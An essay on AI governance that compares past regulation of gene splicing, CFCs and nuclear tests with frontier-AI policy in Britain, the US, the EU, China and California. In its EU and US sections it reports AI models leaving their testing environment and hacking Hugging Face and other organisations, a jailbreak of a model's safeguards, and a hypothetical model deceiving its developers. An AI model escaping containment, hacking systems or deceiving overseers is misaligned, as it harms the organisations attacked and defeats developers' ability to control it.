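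Alarm about gene splicing had less effect in Washington. Congress had two bills to regulate the research before it by March 1977, when protesters at the National Academy of Sciences sang "We shall not be cloned". Fourteen more bills followed, and people expected Congress to pass something, but it passed none of them. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and the case for a law weakened as experiments continued without the feared disasters. The lack of disasters also led the NIH to relax its guidelines, but they survived several changes of president and still exist in amended form.

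This is a counterexample to the claim that governments never restrict a dangerous technology without public awareness. Experts identified a possible catastrophe, and an agency adopted rules and had the money to enforce them, before most voters could have had an opinion. It's a weaker example of controlling a danger, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared. The rules never had to prevent an experiment that was both very profitable and catastrophic. They also applied mainly to scientists who depended on one funder, and many of those scientists had asked for rules themselves.

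### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

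Molina and Rowland held a press conference to call for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. They warned that losing 10% of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. The industry's response included full-page newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine's suggestion that the two chemists were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

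American consumers believed the chemists, and Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) gives a smaller fall for a different measure, the fluorocarbons released from aerosols, which dropped from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, or roughly 41%. On either measure, much of the reduction came before the law. People gave up very little by switching, since pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and other propellants were already available, often at lower prices. SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and competitors followed.

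In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that aerosol use would probably have to fall in the long run, but that waiting two years for better evidence would do no serious harm. Within a month, federal agencies began announcing plans for a phase-out, according to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. Public concern therefore probably influenced the timing more than the Academy's advice did. The government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, and Sunstein reports that aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

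Public interest then collapsed, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes the journalist Paul Brodeur's account that concern "virtually disappeared" because most Americans thought the danger was over. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on other uses of CFCs, but it made little progress because new Academy reports lowered the predicted ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. The aerosol ban lasted, but it only delayed the damage, because by the mid-1980s CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols.

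The issue revived in May 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey published evidence that ozone above Antarctica had fallen by about 40%. Japanese scientists had reported low ozone there in 1984 without recognising what it meant, and few people noticed. Joseph Farman, a scientist at the Survey, quickly organised news conferences about the new finding. The loss soon became known as the "ozone hole". Its cause was still in dispute, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes it as "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

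In September 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, backed international limits after years of resistance. Maxwell and Briscoe trace this mainly to self-interest. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity and thin profits. DuPont had identified substitutes in the 1970s, but they cost three to ten times as much as CFCs, depending on the estimate, and customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were legal. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont expected to be good at making them. The company also thought strict American rules were coming anyway and preferred limits that bound its foreign competitors too.

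DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. In March 1988 it promised to stop making the most damaging CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had refused to do so (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). A major scientific assessment had come out in between, which supports the company's account. But DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, and Smith (1998) points out that it gave different explanations to different audiences, so its real strategy is hard to establish.

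Governments also weighed their own costs and benefits. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action, while Reagan's officials were still arguing among themselves. A study by the White House economic advisers helped settle the argument by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein stresses that the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by half. Later amendments required a full phase-out and provided money for poorer countries to take part. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty, and by 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the controlled substances.

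The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. doubts that the public mattered much. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, he argues that the usual story, in which public demand leads to a treaty and then to substitutes, is poorly supported at every step. An earlier version of the essay, Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, cites a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern". The essay also finds very little news coverage between 1977 and 1985.

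That is good evidence that ozone wasn't a top priority for voters when the United States joined the treaty. But public alarm could still have mattered, because the alarm of the mid-1970s had already changed what DuPont stood to lose. Europe offers a rough comparison. European governments had access to the same research, but Sunstein describes their publics as relatively indifferent. Most of those governments adopted only weak measures in the 1970s, and European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays and resisted controls for longer. The comparison can't isolate the effect of public opinion, because other things differed too, such as how much Britain earned from exporting CFCs.

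Consumers drove the first American limits, helped by cheap alternatives. A decade later, the ozone hole put the issue back on the agenda, and the prospect of profitable substitutes persuaded the largest producer to support limits. The evidence on the ozone layer was incomplete both times. None of this required the public to keep ozone among its top concerns for thirteen years.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

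Scholars have compared AI with all of these cases. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz thinks such comparisons can be useful, including as warnings about approaches that failed, though critics often object that the technologies are too different. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) summarises a 2015 comparison of Asilomar with AI, which found that both involved fairly new risks and complicated reasoning about them.

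That resemblance makes the campaigns over fallout and ozone harder to repeat. Those campaigners could point to radioactive teeth, skin cancer and pictures of a hole the size of the United States. There is no equivalent evidence for the risk of losing control of AI. Public anger about visible harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs may produce rules that deal only with those harms, as the test ban did with fallout.

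The number of actors is a less clear-cut difference. Three governments carried out nearly all the nuclear tests of the 1950s. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, quotes an estimate that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI involves more diverse actors, moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition. Still, only a few companies build the most capable models, so frontier AI looks more like CFCs than that argument implies. But others can copy methods and model files far more easily than they could build a chemical plant.

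The ozone comparison is weakest on cost. CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, a small part of its sales, and it could sell customers a replacement. Some AI companies have little other business, and nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would earn them as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists available alternatives among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and financial help for poorer countries. Maxwell and Briscoe's advice to look for companies that would gain from regulation may still apply, since a developer that already meets a safety standard has a reason to want its rivals to meet it too. Such developers could support testing requirements, but they are much less likely to support stopping development.

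Any limit also needs some way of catching cheats. In 1958 experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. Negotiations for a full test ban broke down over this, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity. But an outsider can't tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it is training a dangerous model or running an ordinary one. An international limit on training would therefore need inspections or monitoring inside the facilities.

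## Rules made on expert advice: Britain, the United States, the EU and China

In 2023 AI researchers made two public appeals that reached heads of government within months. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The heads of nearly all the leading labs, with Meta the main exception, signed the extinction statement of May, which was presumably easier to sign because it proposed no particular measure.

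No laboratory paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, was "pretty hopeful" about a summit the British government was planning, and thought it now offered the best chance of slowing development.

### From the warnings to Bletchley

Politicians responded to both appeals. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter. They disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and they asked the American and European presidents to call a summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in an annual address to the Parliament. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October and added that nobody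 needed to lose sleep over the risk. His response is a clear example of the insider route, because he was acting on the experts' warning while telling voters not to worry about it.

These quotations show that leaders had noticed the statement, but not that it changed what they did, because they had other reasons to act. AI had been in the news since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the heads of AI companies had direct access to leaders. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) describes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic meeting Sunak in Downing Street in May 2023, shortly before the statement came out. Sunak also had his own motive. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes the summit as an effort to put Britain at the forefront of global work on AI risk.

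The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its organisers limited it to the most advanced models, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with moving long-term risks to the front of the discussion. Besides the Bletchley Declaration, which China also signed, the main result was a promise by AI companies to give governments early access to their systems. The promise, like the Declaration, was not binding, and Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that it came with few details.

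Voters had little to do with Britain's AI summit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill judged the event a success that voters were unlikely to notice.

Britain's AI Safety Institute has proved more durable than the promises. It grew out of a small government taskforce, and *On the UK Summit* quotes the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, calling it "a start-up inside government". Its job was to hire researchers who could test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Sunak gave the institute no legal power to demand a model or block its release. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It was still testing new models in 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)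 lists it among the bodies that together spent thousands of hours attacking that model's safeguards before launch. The institute survived a change of government even though almost no voter had asked for it, but it still depended on companies' cooperation.

### Biden's order and its repeal

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that set the first binding American rule on frontier AI. An aide later said that a *Mission: Impossible* film had added to his worries about AI. The order required companies to report certain training runs to the government and share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

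The threshold was 10^26 operations, counting every addition and multiplication a computer performs while training the model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, about a fifth of that, and no public model was thought to have reached the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies didn't need approval to cross either threshold, and a company that reported alarming test results could still legally release the model.

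The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump had campaigned on repealing it and did so on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The rule's lack of public support seems to be part of the explanation. Most voters had probably never heard of a reporting threshold, so a candidate could promise to abolish it without losing votes. But the same document revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, including some on immigration and climate, which voters knew a great deal about. Congress had also never turned the AI order into law, so a new president could revoke it.

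Governments' mood also changed abroad. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI *Action* Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told attendees that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. Brookings observed in an essay that policymakers at Paris had moved away from existential risk. It approved of the change because it thought more urgent harms should come first and AI firms weren't close to building anything that could threaten humanity. Nine months after that essay appeared, the US Treasury was treating a new model as a possible threat to the banking system.

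The American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced at Bletchley, also lost the word "safety" when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its first director left soon after the inauguration, and in 2026 officials dismissed a new head, a former Anthropic employee, after only days. But Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. This is close to what Peters and Hogwood called succession, since the staff and much of the work continued under a narrower purpose. Funding was modest, with Congress approving up to $10 million in January 2026 specifically to expand the centre.

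### The European Union's duties for the largest models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by how it was used and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT made that approach look outdated, and in 2023 the Parliament added duties for companies that build such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with self-regulation, partly to protect young European AI companies. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. The dispute was mostly between officials, legislators and companies. ChatGPT had raised public interest in AI, but there's little sign that voters' fear of extinction decided what went into the Act.

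The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale, with serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The provider must then:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
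- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to comply with the Act. It lists four risks that providers must examine: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. The Act is the clearest case of binding law on catastrophic AI risk, including loss of control.

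It also survived an attempt to loosen the rules. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The law firm Sorainen notes that the package also banned AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay didn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

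The delay to the EU's hiring rules is some evidence against the view that public awareness decides which rules last. AI that sorts job applications visibly affects many more Europeans than a frontier model escaping control does, yet the hiring rules were the ones delayed. The high-risk rules bind a huge number of ordinary businesses, which had reason to lobby for more time, whereas the systemic-risk duties bind a handful of developers, most of them American. The ban on sexual deepfakes fits the public-awareness view better, since anybody can understand that harm.

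Enforcement of the EU's AI Act began only on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A report that Lawfare cites recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

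The first hard case arose before the EU's new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a trade association that described Europe's response as "silence", and a Commission official who planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

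The Commission then became more forceful. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was time for the companies to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. By mid-October it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

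Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Act may not cover rogue models that escape from testing, because it excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawmakers wanted to leave research free, which is reasonable for most software. But a model that could evade human control might do so in the laboratory, months before anybody sells it. If the exclusion applies, Europe's rules are binding and durable but begin too late for the danger that worries people most. The Commission's decision on whether it applies will be a better guide to the value of the systemic-risk duties than the size of any fine.

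### How Mythos changed American policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* The administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, although the Pentagon had recently declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. Platformer reported that the White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

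Officials started considering ideas they had spent a year denouncing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that models should reach the public only after they are proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Inside the government, Bessent pressed for faster action, and *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash with the White House cyber office. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector.

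David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was on the other side. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks got the government testing period cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, and kept participation voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered". Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out using it to require a licence.

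Analysts disagreed about who had won. CSIS named accelerationists the winners in the title of its analysis, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government test of dangerous ability is a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order provided. The argument has some merit, since the amount of computation used in training is only a crude guide to what a model can do. But the new test measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as keeping systems aligned with human values, to security.

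Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model that the company had just released to the public. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company then switched both models off for everyone.

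Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous it was.

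The directive's legal basis was weak. Commerce had treated access to a model as an export, though a user who types a question never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, including Russia and China, to justify a ban on nearly all foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the episode arbitrary and suggests that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic.

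The Commerce Department lifted the controls after eighteen days. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to launch more widely.

These events underlie the claim that the United States now licenses frontier AI without admitting it. Conner (2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, sets out Conner's argument that no single step amounts to licensing, but a company that has watched a rival lose its best products overnight can't treat a government request as optional. Conner works for a left-leaning think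 tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

"Licensing" describes what the companies experienced better than it describes the law, because a licence normally has published conditions and an applicant can appeal. The administration finalised its framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. The legal magazine Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing, and Congress had passed none of the bills that might provide it.

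None of these accounts describes voters as a cause. They feature cabinet members, bankers, advisers and company executives responding to something a model could do. Public opinion may have mattered in the background, since Wiles is a political strategist and midterm elections were five months away. But AI ranked far down voters' priorities in polls that summer, and the order dealt with hacking rather than jobs or data centres, the AI issues that had begun to anger people. A government hostile to AI regulation therefore intervened in the release of frontier models without much public pressure, though the measures it adopted were narrow, secret and easy to reverse.

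### China

China is a different kind of test because its government doesn't face competitive elections. It has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes vetting models before release, describes this as veto power over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute cites China as a warning to Washington, but its description is fair. The controls have mostly concerned forbidden content, and a model could satisfy them and still be dangerous in every other respect.

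In November 2026 Chinese official language came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That would in principle include training and testing, which the EU may have left out. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

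Public fear probably wasn't the reason for China's rules. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap could be smaller, because online panels in China overrepresent educated city dwellers and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology the state promotes. There seems to be no Chinese equivalent of the Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted test. Experts are a likelier influence. Prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024.

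This shows that China's elite are concerned about AI, but it doesn't yet show that they are controlling it. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but no law followed in either year. A promise to move faster means little until there is a text that sets limits. *Qiushi* may also have expressed alarm for diplomatic reasons, since China wants a larger part in writing international AI rules and an essay about shared danger supports that ambition.

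### Are expert-led rules fragile?

Advocates of the public route often argue that rules obtained through private persuasion disappear as soon as the persuaded officials leave. Biden's order is their best example. The June order and the export controls could easily disappear too, since both depend on one president's wishes and neither has a public following.

The EU is the strongest evidence against them. Repealing the systemic-risk duties would take a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and the agreement of most member states. The duties have outlasted the safety-minded mood of 2023 and a round of deregulation, without a mass movement to defend them. They have lasted because, unlike Biden's order, they are written into a statute.

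In the EU, a body of officials drafts the laws, and legislators were already halfway through one when the experts raised the alarm. The United States had no such bill, and Congress seldom passes a law against a rich industry unless its members expect to gain or lose votes by it. American experts may therefore need public support to get from an order to a statute, even if their European colleagues didn't. Congress's failure to legislate is consistent with this, but one case can't establish it.

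Nobody has yet had to give up much to comply with Europe's duties, either. Nobody knows whether the Commission would recall a leading American model that millions of Europeans use at work if the developer, and perhaps the White House, objected. Public understanding could matter more in a recall than it did when the law passed, because people who had never heard of the danger would see only that the Commission had taken away a useful product.

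China is weaker evidence about whether such rules last. Its leaders don't have to fear losing office to a party that promises repeal, so a strict limit could last for decades. But they could abandon it in private if they believed the United States was pulling ahead, and Chinese voters, courts and newspapers would have no independent way to stop them.

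## State laws in California and New York, and federal attempts to override them

Congress hasn't passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, but California and New York have. California is the better test of what makes such a law possible, because state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the subject that both reached Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a weaker bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

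### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's order. It also covered some expensive modifications of those models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on that scale from an AI that acted with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime.

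Developers would have had to:

- protect the model from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, all before training began;
- test whether the model could cause critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for damages and seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules.

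The ban on release went further than Biden's order, which only required companies to report.

### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. The American Prospect reported an initial Assembly vote of 41 to 9, after the Senate had approved an earlier version 32 to 1. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic had first lobbied for changes, but the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* found that 65% of Californians supported the bill without them.

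Democrats were divided too. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, opposed the bill. Its supporters included a large service workers' union and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress said lawmakers were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that misreadings of the text caused some of the dispute and influenced the final amendments.

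Newsom had a month to decide whether to sign the bill. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported heavy lobbying by industry figures on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities, some of whom had signed an open letter supporting it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that California needed rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

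Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only large models is hard to take at face value, because he later signed SB 53, which excludes small models at least as thoroughly. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His demand for evidence is more believable, since he commissioned a report immediately after vetoing SB 1047.

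Money was probably another reason for the veto. "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation," Newsom told a software company's conference, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation. Few people in Sacramento could judge the technical arguments, so when many in the industry called the bill dangerous, a veto may have looked like the cautious choice. This is close to Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which politicians depend on business for expertise. SB 1047 was famous in Silicon Valley, but ordinary voters may not have ranked it among their concerns.

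In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills to address what he called "specific, known risks" in his veto message. The legislature's proposals that year included bills on deepfakes, privacy and workplace disruption.

### How the wording changed the polls

Supporters and opponents of the bill both claimed that the public agreed with them. Supporters cited David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which one of the bill's co-sponsors had paid for. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a survey by the polling firm Bold Decision, summarised in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave arguments from both sides, in wording the Institute chose. The Institute agreed on the questions for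 another poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI.

| Poll, 2024 | Who answered | What the question told them | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | Companies must test for "catastrophic harm to society"; no arguments against | 77% | Not given |
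| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, in Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines for "small startup companies"; no arguments in favour | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September | 1,136 US registered voters | Almost the same as in May | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides, agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |

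Support for the bill ranged from 28% to 78% across polls. The supporters' polls described a company that discovers its AI could help create biological weapons and must then add "reasonable safeguards", which is hard to oppose. Bold Decision's respondents first read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs, and then that companies might leave because of the bill and its "state bureaucrats". The survey's line about small startups was misleading, because very few could spend $100 million on training a model. The American Prospect criticised the survey as a push poll, meaning one designed to change opinions rather than measure them.

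The poll Ball helped to write is the most credible, because a critic had accepted the questions before anyone knew the answers. Its result was close to that of the Institute's own poll in July, so the July wording probably hadn't inflated support much. But another question in the same poll listed prominent people and organisations on each side, names that voters would have heard in a real campaign. On that question, only 48% agreed more with the supporters, and 33% agreed more with the opponents.

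Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from a question that asked whether Newsom should sign the bill but offered no "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute had included that option in a July poll of Californians, and found that 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure. Among those who chose a side, 79% wanted him to sign, which nearly matches the YouGov result, but the YouGov question couldn't show how many people were unsure.

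YouGov asked for an opinion "based on what you've heard about this bill", which for most people was presumably the paragraph they had just read. Rosenblatt reports that 87% of likely voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but gives no such figure for SB 1047. These polls are good evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but very weak evidence about whether they knew that a bill requiring such tests was awaiting the governor's decision.

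Newsom had little to fear from the polls either. In July, 47% of respondents said that a state legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Another 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, but people can easily say this in a poll without voting that way. California also limits governors to two terms, and Newsom was in his second.

### How SB 53 became law

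After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. The group published its final report in June 2025. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says the report called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and warned that competition was undermining safety. The report also recommended that outsiders assess companies' safety work.

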